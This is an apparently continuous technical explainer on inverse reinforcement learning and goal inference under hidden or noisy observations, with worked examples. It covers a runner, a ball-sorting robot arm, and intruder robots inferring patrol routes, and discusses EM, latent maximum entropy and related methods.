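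Here the robot acts on its guess, so a wrong guess affects what happens next. Jain and Argall measure confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. Below 30 percentage points the robot gives no help, and above 90 it gives the maximum, with its own commands making up 70 per cent of the arm's movement. With only two possible goals, odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a gap of just over 90 points, so a 3-unit detour would trigger the maximum help. Jain and Argall report that their method outperformed existing ones in a study with 12 able-bodied people who had never operated a robot arm. The intended users have motor impairments and may move the joystick in ways that fit the model less well.

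Choosing the size of the weights is a practical problem here too, because it determines how quickly the robot becomes confident. Jain and Argall set the size once, from a pilot experiment. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) presents a method that estimates how strongly each target is seeking its goal, along with the goal itself. Both methods allow the goal to change during a movement, as does the method in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026). A later section covers such changes.

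Other researchers have dropped the assumption that the demonstrator takes a nearly efficient path. The algorithm in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) keeps many guesses at once, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it, so it can attribute a wrong turn to a bad plan. The system in *GRAIL* (2026) needs no model of good behaviour. It learns a separate policy for each goal by imitating demonstrations labelled with that goal, then finds the policy that best explains a new path. If drivers always take the same scenic detour to the airport, this system will count the detour as evidence that a driver is going there, while PROCAB may count it as evidence against. But this system needs demonstrations for every goal, whereas PROCAB can assess a destination that no driver in its data visited.

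All of these methods choose from a list of possible goals. If the true goal isn't on the list, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals, and the learner may be very confident in a wrong one. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses this by using the observations to generate possible goals, which the learner then weighs in the usual way. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), the possible goals are short computer programs, which can describe the order of the steps in a task as well as its final state.

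### Demonstrators who want to be understood

So far, the demonstrator has behaved as if nobody were watching. But people often move in a way that makes their goal clear, which roboticists call legible motion. A woman might reach for the left of two cups while a robot waits to pick up the other. If she reaches straight for her cup, the start of the movement could lead to either one. The robot can tell much sooner if she swings her hand out to the left, because that would be a long detour to the right cup.

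Suppose the swing gives her 1 unit less reward than the straight reach. Alone, she would choose it 27 per cent of the time, but with the robot watching she chooses it 80 per cent of the time. An analyst who later studies the recordings and assumes that she was only trying to get her cup will have to infer that she likes the swing itself, by an amount b, where b − 1 = log(0.8/0.2), so b ≈ 2.39. The analyst has mistaken her wish to be understood for a taste for wide movements, and will wrongly predict that she usually makes them when alone.

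*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies demonstrators who signal to the learner itself. It describes a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. A hidden goal is a special case of this unknown reward. The human has a reason to teach because the robot will act on what it learns.

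In one example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if she considered only her own two items. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that she likes them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. One of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55).

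The robot's inference is false, since she does slightly prefer staples. But she chose her action knowing how the robot would interpret it, and the false conclusion leads it to do what she wants. The analyst of the cup recordings gets no such benefit, because the signals in them were meant for someone else.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrators moving around a grid while a maximum entropy IRL learner inferred the rewards from their paths. A demonstrator that only maximized its own reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so its path revealed little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator that was teaching also visited the second-best area. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of reward weights, the learner earned more reward when it learned from the teaching demonstrations. However, both kinds of demonstrator were programs, and the teaching ones had an exact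 model of the learner.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether a learner should assume that people are teaching. Suppose a robot knows that it is allowed on the pavement and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is also allowed on the grass. It sees a woman walk on the pavement. A literal robot assumes that she isn't teaching and that, if grass is allowed, she is equally likely to walk on either, so it lowers the probability to one third. A robot that expects teaching lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed. If she wasn't teaching, that conclusion is too strong.

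They prove that expecting teaching from someone who isn't teaching never gives a better result than taking a teacher literally. A literal learner does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, provided that the teaching helps it. With a non-teacher, no learner can do better than a literal one, because the literal learner's assumptions about her are correct.

Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of learner on recordings of 60 people crossing grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the person two points, and the learner had to work out which were safe. The literal learner was at least as accurate as the other, even with people whom the experimenters had given a reason to teach. About 30 per cent of these people behaved more like non-teachers, but this explains only part of the result. Giving the learner a more accurate model of people's behaviour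 didn't help, and Milli and Dragan prove that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring the reward.

The test was easier for the literal learner than many real problems would be. People who were teaching often looped over safe tiles several times to show that the tiles were safe. In this experiment a safe tile was always worth zero, so the learner could not conclude that people liked walking on orange tiles. Maximum entropy IRL with unrestricted weights could conclude this, since it would have to match the number of orange tiles they crossed. A robot that acted on the result might then go round in circles on those tiles.

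## Sorting balls with an unseen grip: expectation-maximization

A person has 24 balls to sort into two bins by colour. Half of them are hard and half are soft clay, and the clay ones lose their shape unless she handles them gently. *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* (Bogert, Lin and colleagues, 2016) used recordings of people doing this to teach the job to a robot arm. The balls stood in for fruit, and the clay ones represented ripe fruit. Motion-capture cameras tracked the person's arm and a video camera showed which ball she was holding, but nothing measured how hard she squeezed.

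The task has four types of ball, with six of each. In the learner's model, a state consists of the ball's type, its location, whether the hand is holding it, and how long the last action took, in 12 bands from under 0.3 seconds to over 1.3 seconds. The actions include gentle and firm versions of both grabbing and releasing. The reward has 12 features: four for putting each type of ball in the first bin, four for putting each type in the second, and four for handling each type gently. The recordings provide averages for the eight bin features but not for the four gentle-handling features.

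The simplest response is to leave the unseen actions out of the count. The learner then has no evidence about gentle handling, so the weights on it stay at zero, as if the person didn't care how she held the clay. A robot with that reward would favor a firm grip, because this arm drops more balls when it holds them loosely.

Another option is to fill each gap with the most probable action. Bogert and colleagues reject this for cases where two actions have similar effects, as the two grips do. If each grab of a clay ball had a 60 per cent chance of being gentle, this method would record all of them as gentle.

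### A constraint that contains its own answer

Maximum entropy IRL matches the model's feature averages to the recorded ones. Wang, Schuurmans and Zhao (2012), in *The Latent Maximum Entropy Principle*, proposed a way to do this when part of the record is missing. Write y for the part of a path that the learner saw, z for the part it missed, and P̃(y) for the share of the record that looks like y. Their method chooses the distribution with the highest entropy for which

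the sum over y and z of P(y, z) × f(y, z) = the sum over y of P̃(y) × the sum over z of P(z | y) × f(y, z)

The left side is the model's feature average, as before. The right side replaces the recorded average. For each y the learner saw, it averages the features over every z that might have gone with it, weighted by probability. If nothing is hidden, each y has only one possible z, and the equation becomes ordinary feature matching.

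The difficulty is that P(z | y) also comes from the model. It equals P(y, z) divided by the sum of P(y, z′) over all possible hidden parts z′, so the unknown distribution appears on both sides of the equation, including in a denominator on the right. *Notes on Generalizing the Maximum Entropy Principle to Uncertain Data* (Bogert, 2021) describes this as a dependency of the feature averages on the learned model.

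An invented example shows how this affects the set of solutions. Every day a runner leaves a car park either by an open path, which takes 2 minutes, or through a wood, where she can take a 1-minute path or a 4-minute path. A camera in the car park records which way she sets off but can't see into the wood. She goes through the wood on 80 per cent of days, and the only feature is the number of minutes she takes.

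Let w be the model's probability that she goes through the wood, and m the average minutes she spends there. The model's average is 2(1 − w) + wm. The filled-in average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8m. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

(w − 0.8) × (m − 2) = 0

A distribution can therefore satisfy the constraint in two ways. Either she goes through the wood 80 per cent of the time, with any division between the two paths there, or her trips through the wood average exactly 2 minutes, with any value of w. In the second case the wood takes as long as the open path, so the overall average doesn't depend on how often she chooses it. On a graph of w against m, these solutions form a cross. The set is not convex, because a convex set contains every blend of its members, and a blend of distributions from different arms generally lies on neither arm. With ordinary feature matching the set of allowed distributions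 is always convex, which is why the original problem had a single answer.

### Restricting the answer to softmax form

The derivative that gave the exponential formula for P(path) now has an extra term, because changing P(y, z) also changes P(z | y), and the resulting equations have no simple solution. Wang and colleagues drop the extra term. What remains is the familiar form, which statisticians call log-linear:

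P(y, z) = exp(θ·f(y, z)) / Z(θ)

In practice this is a restriction, though they present it as an approximation. The learner considers only distributions of this form and looks for weights that satisfy the constraint.

Those weights turn out to have a second description. Let Z_y(θ) be the sum of exp(θ·f(y, z)) over the hidden parts z that could go with y. The probability of seeing y is then Z_y(θ)/Z(θ), and the average log-probability of the record, with its sign reversed, is

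log Z(θ) − the sum over y of P̃(y) × log Z_y(θ)

The slope of log Z is the model's feature average, and the slope of log Z_y is the feature average given y. The slope of the whole expression is therefore the left side of the constraint minus the right side, which is zero exactly when the constraint holds. So the weights that satisfy the constraint (the feasible solutions) are the stationary points of the likelihood, which are its peaks, low points and any other places where it is level.

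Wang and colleagues also word their theorem more loosely, as an equivalence between satisfying the constraint and reaching a local maximum of the likelihood. The runner shows why the difference matters. Three weights per minute satisfy her constraint:

| Weight per minute | Goes through the wood | Takes the long path, when in the wood | Entropy | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.37 | 80% | 2% | 0.57 | highest |
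| −0.23 | 65% | 33% | 1.06 | lowest between the two peaks |
| +0.62 | 80% | 87% | 0.82 | highest |

She may go through the wood to take the short path because she dislikes delay, or to take the long one because she enjoys a longer run. Both explanations fit the record perfectly, and no amount of further data from the car park would distinguish them. The weight of −0.23, which lies on the other arm of the cross, also satisfies the constraint, but it predicts that she goes through the wood on 65 per cent of days, when she actually did so on 80 per cent.

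### Where the convexity goes

The expression the learner minimizes is now one convex function minus others. Log Z is convex, as it was in the fully observed case, and each log Z_y is convex for the same reason. When nothing is hidden, Z_y has a single term, so log Z_y is θ·f, which is linear in θ, and subtracting it leaves the expression convex. When Z_y has several terms, log Z_y curves upwards, and subtracting it adds downward curvature to the expression.

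The second derivative shows by how much:

curvature = the variance of the features under the model − the average variance of the features given what the learner saw

The first variance measures how uncertain the features are before the learner looks at the record, and the second measures how uncertain they remain afterwards, averaged over the record. With several features, both become covariance matrices. The curvature is positive where seeing y reduces the uncertainty on average, but some observations increase the uncertainty and can make the curvature negative. This happens at a weight of −0.23, on the hump between the two solutions, where the variance of the runner's minutes is 1.31 under the model. Once the learner knows she went through the wood, the variance rises to 2, because the 2-minute path is ruled out and only the extremes of 1 and 4 remain. On the 20 per cent of days when she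 took the open path, the variance is zero. The average over the record is therefore 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the curvature is 1.31 − 1.6 = −0.29. At the two solutions the curvature is positive, at 0.14 for the dislike of delay and 0.41 for the liking.

Hidden data does not always have this effect. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* (2021) considers measurements that follow a bell curve of known spread, but the learner sees only ranges, such as "between 160 and 170 centimetres". If each range is convex, meaning it has no gaps, the variance within it is smaller than the variance of the whole curve, and finding the centre of the curve remains a convex problem. The runner's wood is a range with a gap, because it contains 1 and 4 minutes but not 2. If both paths through the wood took longer than the open one, only one weight would fit her record.

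In a real task, a learner usually can't check the curvature everywhere in advance. The driver's hidden traffic report in an earlier section produced two peaks of unequal height. With 12 weights and a long path, there may be many more peaks.

### Filling in the grip, then refitting

The right side of the constraint is hard to handle only because it changes with the weights, so expectation-maximization holds it fixed while refitting them. It uses the current weights to estimate the missing feature averages, refits the weights to those averages as if they had been recorded, and repeats.

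To see why this works, start with an identity. For any hidden part z, log P(y) = log P(y, z) − log P(z | y). Average both sides over z, using the probabilities given by the current weights θ_old, and then over the record. The log-likelihood L(θ) splits into two parts:

L(θ) = Q(θ, θ_old) + C(θ, θ_old)

Q is the average of log P(y, z; θ), and C is minus the average of log P(z | y; θ). For a given θ_old, C is smallest when θ = θ_old, because no other distribution gives a higher average log-probability to outcomes drawn from P(z | y; θ_old). Moving the weights away from θ_old therefore cannot lower C, so any move that raises Q raises L by at least as much. *A Latent-Variable Formulation of the Poisson Canonical Polyadic Tensor Model* (2025), a statistics paper on a different kind of data, states the same fact as a lower bound. Shifted by a constant, Q never exceeds L and equals it at the current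 weights.

Putting the log-linear form into Q gives

Q(θ, θ_old) = θ·f̂_old − log Z(θ)

where f̂_old is the vector of filled-in feature averages. This is the objective of ordinary maximum entropy IRL with its sign reversed, so the hard problem becomes a series of easy convex ones. Each round has two steps:

1. The E-step (for expectation) calculates the probability of every possible hidden part, given the current weights and what the learner saw, and averages the features accordingly.
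2. The M-step (for maximization) runs maximum entropy IRL with those averages as its target and returns new weights.

The algorithm stops when the M-step leaves the weights unchanged. The model's averages then equal the averages that the same model filled in, as the original constraint requires.

Suppose that, for one type of clay ball, 80 per cent of gentle grabs and 30 per cent of firm grabs are slow, and that the learner knows both figures. In the record, 70 per cent of grabs are slow. The only weight, θ, is the reward for being gentle, so P(gentle) = σ(θ). The learner starts with θ = 0, which implies that half of all grabs are gentle. By Bayes' rule, a slow grab then has a 73 per cent chance of having been gentle and a fast one 22 per cent, so the E-step estimates the share of gentle grabs as 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.22 ≈ 0.58. The M-step finds the weight that gives this share, log(0.58/0.42)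 ≈ 0.3. The next two rounds raise the estimate to 63 and then 67 per cent. It reaches 78 per cent after ten rounds and approaches 80 per cent, where the predicted share of slow grabs, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, matches the record.

EM slows down near the solution, where each round closes about 19 per cent of the remaining gap. This matches the share of uncertainty about the grip that the timing removes, since seeing the timing reduces the grip's variance from 0.16 to 0.13, also about 19 per cent. EM takes smaller steps when the record leaves more hidden.

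The M-step doesn't have to run to completion, because any increase in Q is enough. Wang and colleagues use iterative scaling, which raises or lowers each feature's weight to bring the model's average for that feature closer to its target. In a small test on a network with five visible and three hidden units, four scaling updates per round reached a good fit faster than one update did.

The E-step can take much more computation. In his doctoral thesis, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, Bogert (2016) points out that the number of ways to complete a hidden stretch grows exponentially with its length. With three hidden places and four possible moves, there are 12 possibilities at each step and nearly 250,000 over five steps. Bogert also tries a faster version that samples completions at random, which a later section covers along with noisy sensors.

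The grip example has only one solution, so EM reaches it from any starting point. In the runner example, the result depends on where θ starts. If θ starts at zero, the model's average is 2.33 minutes and the filled-in average is 2.40, so the M-step raises the weight. Later rounds raise it further, and the algorithm ends at +0.62, the liking for longer runs. It reaches −1.37 only if θ starts below −0.23. Bogert and colleagues therefore run EM from several random starting points. A learner that does this with the runner will find both solutions and has to choose one.

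### Highest entropy or highest likelihood?

Bogert and colleagues follow Wang and colleagues in running EM from several starting points and keeping the result with the highest entropy, on the principle that a model should include no assumptions beyond those the data require. Statisticians usually keep the result with the highest likelihood instead.

When nothing is hidden, the question doesn't arise, since the weights that maximize the likelihood also give the highest-entropy distribution that matches the record. A theorem in the paper by Bogert and colleagues extends this claim to hidden data, saying that the reward with the highest likelihood also maximizes the entropy. That is true within a single M-step, where the target averages are fixed. Between solutions it generally isn't, as Wang and colleagues had already shown. They prove that at every solution

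log-likelihood = −(entropy of the complete paths) + (entropy of the hidden part, given what the learner saw)

If the last term were the same at every solution, the solution with the highest entropy would have the lowest likelihood. The term usually varies, so the two rules may or may not agree.

Wang and colleagues compared the rules in four simulated set-ups, where the points came from several overlapping clusters and the hidden variable was each point's cluster. For each data set they ran EM from 300 random starts, picked one solution by each rule, and measured how far its predictions were from the true distribution of the points. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size. With small samples the entropy rule did better in all four set-ups. It kept its advantage in two of them as the samples grew, but the likelihood rule became slightly better in the other two, from about 500 points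 in one and 1,000 in the other. On the classic measurements of 150 iris flowers, with the species removed, the entropy rule's solution put 12 per cent of the flowers in the wrong group, compared with 24 per cent for the likelihood rule's.

Part of the reason is that overfitting can raise the likelihood. In a cluster model, the likelihood grows without limit as one cluster shrinks onto a single data point. The collapsed solution has an entropy of minus infinity, so the entropy rule never selects it.

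Most of these tests measured how well a solution predicted the visible data. Someone inferring a reward also needs the hidden part to be right, and the entropy rule is biased there. The runner's two solutions predict the camera's record equally well, but the entropy is 0.57 if she dislikes delay and 0.82 if she likes it. The rule selects the second solution, which has higher entropy because a runner who likes delay divides her trips more evenly among the paths. If she runs through the wood to save time, the rule gets the sign of her preference wrong. More generally, a demonstrator who makes good use of private information behaves predictably once the learner takes that information into account, so the correct explanation has low entropy. The rule would also pick the false peak for the driver who hears the traffic report, since a slight liking for delay makes her choices more random.

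Radford Neal pointed out to Wang and colleagues another problem with taking the principle literally. Their introductory example is a set of people's heights, without each person's sex, that has one peak for men and one for women. They want a hidden label to produce two bell curves. Neal observed that a single bell curve with labels assigned by coin toss also satisfies the constraints, and that no solution has higher entropy. Wang and colleagues exclude it by requiring that the hidden and visible parts not be independent. That requirement doesn't remove the runner's weight of −0.23, which has the highest entropy of all her solutions but doesn't fit the record. The EM algorithm protects the learner from that weight because it increases the likelihood, so it moves away from a low point of the likelihood unless it starts exactly there.

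Bogert and colleagues don't report which solutions the likelihood rule would have chosen in their experiments. A learner with good reason to think the demonstrator is skilled might prefer a different rule, such as testing each solution on new roads or paths where the solutions' predictions differ.

### A fugitive in the forest

In the first experiment by Bogert and colleagues, a simulation, a drone watches a fugitive cross a three-by-four grid of sectors towards a safe one. The reward has three weights, one for the safe sector, one for a penalty in the sector next to it, and one for a small penalty on every move. Each move succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The drone sees up to 50 five-step paths from different starting points, but trees hide some of the sectors, and while the fugitive is under them the drone can't see where he is or what he does.

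The researchers compared EM, run from 10 random starts, with two other methods. The first was maximum entropy IRL with the hidden stretches left out. The second was IRL*, an earlier method by Bogert and Doshi, which matches feature averages over the visible sectors only and searches for weights without using the slope. They measured each method's error as the value the fugitive would lose, under his true reward, if he followed the policy that was best under the learned one. An error of zero means the learned reward leads to behaviour as good as his own, even if the weights differ. They plotted averages over 100 runs.

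With no trees, EM produced the same errors as maximum entropy IRL, as it should when no data are missing. Errors fell for all three methods as the drone saw more paths, and IRL* did slightly better than the other two. Bogert attributes this advantage to some of the five-step paths ending before the fugitive reached safety, so the methods that count features along paths counted no visit to safety on those paths.

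The researchers also hid the last column of the grid, which contains both the safe sector and the penalty sector. The method that leaves out hidden stretches then had no data on the fugitive collecting either reward, and its error stayed well above zero however many paths it had. The errors of EM and IRL* both eventually fell to zero, because a reward that the fugitive collects out of sight still affects his route to it, and both methods can use that information. The difference between EM and the method that leaves out hidden stretches was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

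With a fixed patch of forest, EM did better in the experiment than ignoring the problem, but not better than IRL*. EM has a clearer advantage when the hidden area changes from path to path, as it would if the drone moved. The other two methods cannot be used then, because they need the same sectors to be hidden every time. EM only needs to know which sectors were hidden on each path, and its error again fell as the number of paths increased.

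The simulation also suited EM in ways that a real chase might not. The fugitive followed exactly the kind of decision process that the learner assumed, and the learner knew the map, the three features and the chance that a move would fail.

### Eleven squashed balls, five, and none

In the robot experiment, each method learned a reward from a recording of one person sorting 24 balls, and the arm then used that reward to sort 24 balls. As a check, the researchers ran maximum entropy IRL on the same recording with the true grips added.

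| Method | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged | Grip on soft red balls | Grip on soft green balls | Grip on hard balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden grips left out | 23 | 1 | 11 | firm | firm | firm |
| IRL* | 21 | 3 | 5 | gentle | firm | gentle |
| EM | 23 | 1 | 0 | gentle | gentle | firm |
| Grips visible | 23 | 1 | 0 | gentle | gentle | firm |

With the hidden grips left out, the robot squeezed every ball and damaged 11 of the 12 soft ones. IRL* produced the right grip only for the red balls, and that may have been luck, since it had almost no evidence about grip. It also made the robot hold the hard balls gently, which probably explains the extra drops. After four rounds, EM settled on a reward that made the robot act just as it did when the grips were visible.

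The gap between 11 damaged balls and none is large, and sorting more balls with the same rewards probably wouldn't change it much, because the damage depends on the grip that each reward leads to. But each reward came from a single demonstration. Another demonstration, even by the same person, might have given EM less helpful timings, and the experiment doesn't show how often EM would then choose the wrong grip.

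The researchers also told the learner a lot about what was missing. Their list of actions included gentle and firm versions of grabbing and releasing, and their list of features had an entry for handling each type of ball gently. EM had to infer which balls the person handled gently, but not that grip existed or might matter. No setting of the 12 weights could have expressed a different kind of explanation, such as the clay surviving because she picked it up from underneath.

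The only clue to the grip in that list was time. Bogert and colleagues suggest that a learner could also use the fruit being undamaged at the end, but none of the states in their model records damage. Gentle grabs and releases took slightly longer on average than firm ones, with a lot of overlap. The researchers used the true grips to tell the learner how long each kind of action takes. According to Bogert's thesis, they built the timing distributions from the recordings, assuming the actual action was known. So although the paths EM learned from didn't include the grips, EM interpreted those paths using a model built with them.

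In the example with one type of clay ball, suppose that half of all grabs were slow, whether gentle or firm. The timing would then give no information about the grip, and the E-step would return whatever share of gentle grabs the current weight implied. EM would stop after one round at its starting weight. Every weight would fit the record equally well, so the entropy rule would give a weight of zero, and the reward would not depend on grip. Without the true grips, the learner would have to estimate the timings along with the weights. Swapping the labels "gentle" and "firm" throughout would then fit the record just as well, so the learner might conclude that the person gripped the clay firmly and the ping-pong balls gently.

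Timing can also mislead, because a grab may be slow when the ball is further away or when clay sticks to the table. If such delays were more common with one type of ball, EM would attribute them to gentleness and infer a preference that the person doesn't have.

The learned weights show how narrow the success was. In both the EM fit and the fit with visible grips, the 12 weights add up to about 1, so we can compare them as shares of the total. With the grips visible, gentle handling gets a weight of 0.5000 for the red balls and 0.4991 for the green. EM gives it 0.37 for the red balls but only 0.0109 for the green. The robot nevertheless held the green balls gently, and we can work out roughly why. EM gave a weight of 0.1647 to putting a green ball in its proper bin. The robot's model says that it drops 11 per cent of balls with a firm grip and 17 per cent with a gentle one, and a dropped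 ball earns nothing for the bin. If the robot receives the reward for gentleness whether or not it drops the ball, the two options are worth

firm: 0.89 × 0.1647 ≈ 0.1466

gentle: 0.83 × 0.1647 + 0.0109 ≈ 0.1476

The gentle grip is worth about 0.001 more than the firm one for the green balls, compared with a margin of over 0.36 for the red balls. The robot would have chosen the firm grip for the green balls if its gripper had been slightly clumsier or the timings in the demonstration slightly different. In another chapter, the thesis gives the robot's drop rates as 1 per cent with a firm grip and 10 per cent with a gentle one. With those rates and the same learned weights, the firm grip would be worth 0.163 and the gentle one 0.159, so the robot would have squeezed all six green balls.

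## Patrolling robots seen in glimpses or only heard

In a task that Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2014, a robot hides in a room off a hallway that other robots patrol. It has to reach a goal further along the hallway before a patroller spots it, but it can see only part of the route from there. It watches the patrollers for a while, infers their reward, uses it to predict how they move when out of view, and picks a moment to go. Researchers have since tried several methods on the task.

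*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) uses a version with two guards, who can each see up to three grid cells ahead. The guards' reward has six features, one for moving to a new cell and one for being in each of five regions of the map. The true weights are 0.57 for moving to a new cell, 0.43 for one of the regions and zero for the rest. The intruder doesn't know these weights, or where the guards turn round. It needs to forecast the guards' movements, whereas the ball-sorting robot needs to learn the demonstrator's job. A forecast that is wrong by a few seconds may get the intruder caught.

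### Leaving out what happens out of view

Bogert and Doshi's first method was IRL*, described in the previous section. It matches feature averages over the visible cells only, so it doesn't need to fill in missing stretches or sum over their possible completions.

These averages don't preserve the timing of each disappearance. Suppose one guard is out of view for 10 seconds on half its rounds and 50 seconds on the other half, while another is always out of view for 30 seconds. If they behave alike when visible, their averages are the same. But an intruder that needs 25 seconds to cross the hallway could cross during any of the second guard's absences but only half of the first's. Expectation-maximization (EM) can use the timing because it uses only completions that fit between when a guard left and when it came back.

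### Hearing a patroller through the wall

The EM method of the previous section requires each step to be either perfectly visible or completely hidden, but a microphone gives partial information about a step. To use its readings, the learner needs an observation model, which is the probability of each possible reading given what the demonstrator was doing.

In an invented example, a guard chooses on every round between a near loop, which passes the intruder's door, and a far loop. It takes the near loop 70 per cent of the time, so under softmax choice its weight for that loop is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The intruder can only listen. Near rounds sound loud 80 per cent of the time and far rounds 20 per cent, so the intruder hears a loud round 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of the time. If it records every loud round as near and every quiet one as far, it will infer a weight of log(0.62/0.38)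 ≈ 0.49, however long it listens.

A better approach is to keep both possibilities open for each round. Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues did this in *Activity Forecasting* (2012) to predict where pedestrians in a video would walk. They used a hidden variable Markov decision process, in which the pedestrian knows his own position but the observer gets only noisy readings from tracking software. Bogert, Gui and Doshi object in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) that this method does not use the learned model to improve its estimates of where the person was.

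If the intruder starts by assuming that the guard's loops are equally likely and interprets the sounds only once, it estimates that 57 per cent of rounds are near (0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 ≈ 0.57). This is worse than the 62 per cent it would get by taking the sounds at face value. If it keeps reinterpreting the sounds using its latest estimate, as EM did with the hidden grips, the estimate approaches 70 per cent.

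Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, applied EM to real sound. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so a single measurement indicates how far away the patroller is but not which way it is going. For that, the learner needs to hear the sound change. If the patroller moves in a straight line at a steady speed, its squared distance from the microphone is a quadratic function of time, and so

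loudness at time t = k / (at² + bt + c)

The learner fits this curve to the sound it hears during each step and uses the fitted curve as its reading. The observation model therefore depends on both the patroller's state and its action, whereas Kitani and colleagues' model depends only on the state.

Here the whole path is hidden, so the E-step should average the features over every possible path. There are too many paths to do this directly, so Shahryari and Doshi use Gibbs sampling. The learner starts with a guess at the full path, picks one step at random, and redraws it with probabilities that depend on the neighbouring steps, the reading and the current policy. It repeats this many times and averages the features of the paths it passes through. Probable paths come up more often, so the average approaches what the full sum would give.

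They tested the method with two small wheeled robots. The intruder used a range finder when the patroller was in sight and a microphone when it wasn't, and had 30 minutes to learn and reach the goal. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. An intruder that recorded the most likely state and action at each step succeeded in 4, and one that set off at a random time succeeded in 1. Learning clearly helped, but with so few runs the difference between 7 and 4 could easily be chance. In simulation, the advantage over the most-likely-step method grew as the researchers added noise.

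### Uncertain maximum entropy

Shahryari and Doshi maximized the joint entropy of paths and readings. In the resulting formula, the probability of a path and a reading is proportional to exp(θ·f(path)), which doesn't contain the reading. Taken literally, this would make every sound equally likely wherever the patroller was. Their algorithm avoids this problem by using the observation model in the E-step anyway.

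Bogert, Gui and Doshi give a cleaner derivation, which they call the principle of uncertain maximum entropy. Bogert had set out the idea in notes from 2021, with the example of a voice recording in which the listener hears sounds that make some words more likely than others. The learner maximizes the entropy of the paths alone, subject to

the sum over paths of P(path) × f(path) = the sum over readings of P̃(reading) × the sum over paths of P(path | reading) × f(path)

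Here "reading" means everything the sensor recorded along one path, and P(path | reading) is proportional to P(reading | path) × P(path). If the readings determine the path exactly, the constraint is ordinary feature matching. If they determine part of the path exactly and give no information about the rest, it is the latent maximum entropy constraint of the previous section. The observation model doesn't contain θ, so it affects only the E-step and the M-step is the same as before. In this version the M-step uses causal entropy, which makes the method suitable for demonstrators whose actions have uncertain results.

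With unlimited data, the true distribution over paths satisfies the constraint, because averaging P(path | reading) over the readings gives back P(path). In the same way, 70 per cent was the one estimate for the guard that reinterpretation left unchanged. Recording only the most likely path for each reading doesn't give back P(path). Bogert, Gui and Doshi confirmed this on randomly generated problems, where the most-likely method's error levelled off while the new method's kept falling.

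They also simulated a fugitive with a hidden tracking device, moving between 11 locations towards a safe house. A radio tower receives the device's signals, but it locates him less accurately when he is further away and often misses signals from behind a mountain range. EM for missing data could fill in the missed signals, but it treated every location it received as exact. Even when the tower was fairly accurate, EM's error stopped falling at a relatively high level. Apart from a control that received the fugitive's true path, only the uncertain maximum entropy method learned accurately from both the more accurate and the less accurate tower.

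In *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, Bogert and Kothe (2023) restate the principle for problems beyond IRL. They require the chosen distribution to have the log-linear form and to reproduce the record of readings exactly. This rules out false solutions such as the runner's weight of −0.23 in the previous section, which satisfied the latent constraint but predicted too few trips through the wood.

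They also present a theorem that the set of allowed distributions is convex, and conclude from it that a search can't get stuck at a wrong solution. The runner is a counterexample. Her weights of −1.37 and +0.62 both give distributions of the right form and reproduce the camera's record. A blend of the two isn't log-linear, so the allowed set consists of two separate points.

In Bogert and Kothe's tests, on problems with ten possible states, about 57 per cent of runs recovered the true distribution almost exactly, and the others had larger errors. Adding a second noisy channel greatly reduced the errors. In the runner example, a second sensor, such as a camera at the far side of the wood, could likewise show the observer which path the runner had taken.

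### Cheaper ways to add up the possibilities

Even with sampling, EM can be slow, because it has to estimate the hidden paths again after every change in the weights. For paths with missing segments, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) calculates the probability of the visible part directly by solving linear equations. Suppose a guard disappears into a side passage, which leads it to the stairs half the time and into a storeroom the other half. From the storeroom, it reaches the stairs with probability 0.6. The probability that it reappears at the stairs is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. In a larger building, the learner needs one equation for each place, however many routes connect them.

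However, Suresh and Doshi (2021) write in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* that this method requires that the demonstrator never return to an earlier state. A guard on patrol returns to earlier states constantly.

Suresh and Doshi's alternative is to look for the most probable weights given the record, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. It maximizes

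log P(θ) + the sum over records of log (the sum over missing readings and true paths of P(readings, path | θ))

P(θ) is the prior probability of the weights. The inner sum covers the readings that the sensor missed and the hidden states and actions behind all the readings. The method searches forwards and backwards through each gap for probable completions, so it doesn't have to sum over all of them. It then uses gradient ascent on the whole expression instead of EM's alternating steps.

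The expression may still have several peaks, but the prior affects which is highest. In one of their tests, Suresh and Doshi used a bell-shaped prior centred on −1 with a variance of 0.5. For the runner, this would favour a dislike of delay over a liking for it by about 12 to 1. The same prior centred on zero would favour the liking by about 4 to 1. The camera's record doesn't favour either preference, so the prior determines whether she is inferred to like or dislike delay.

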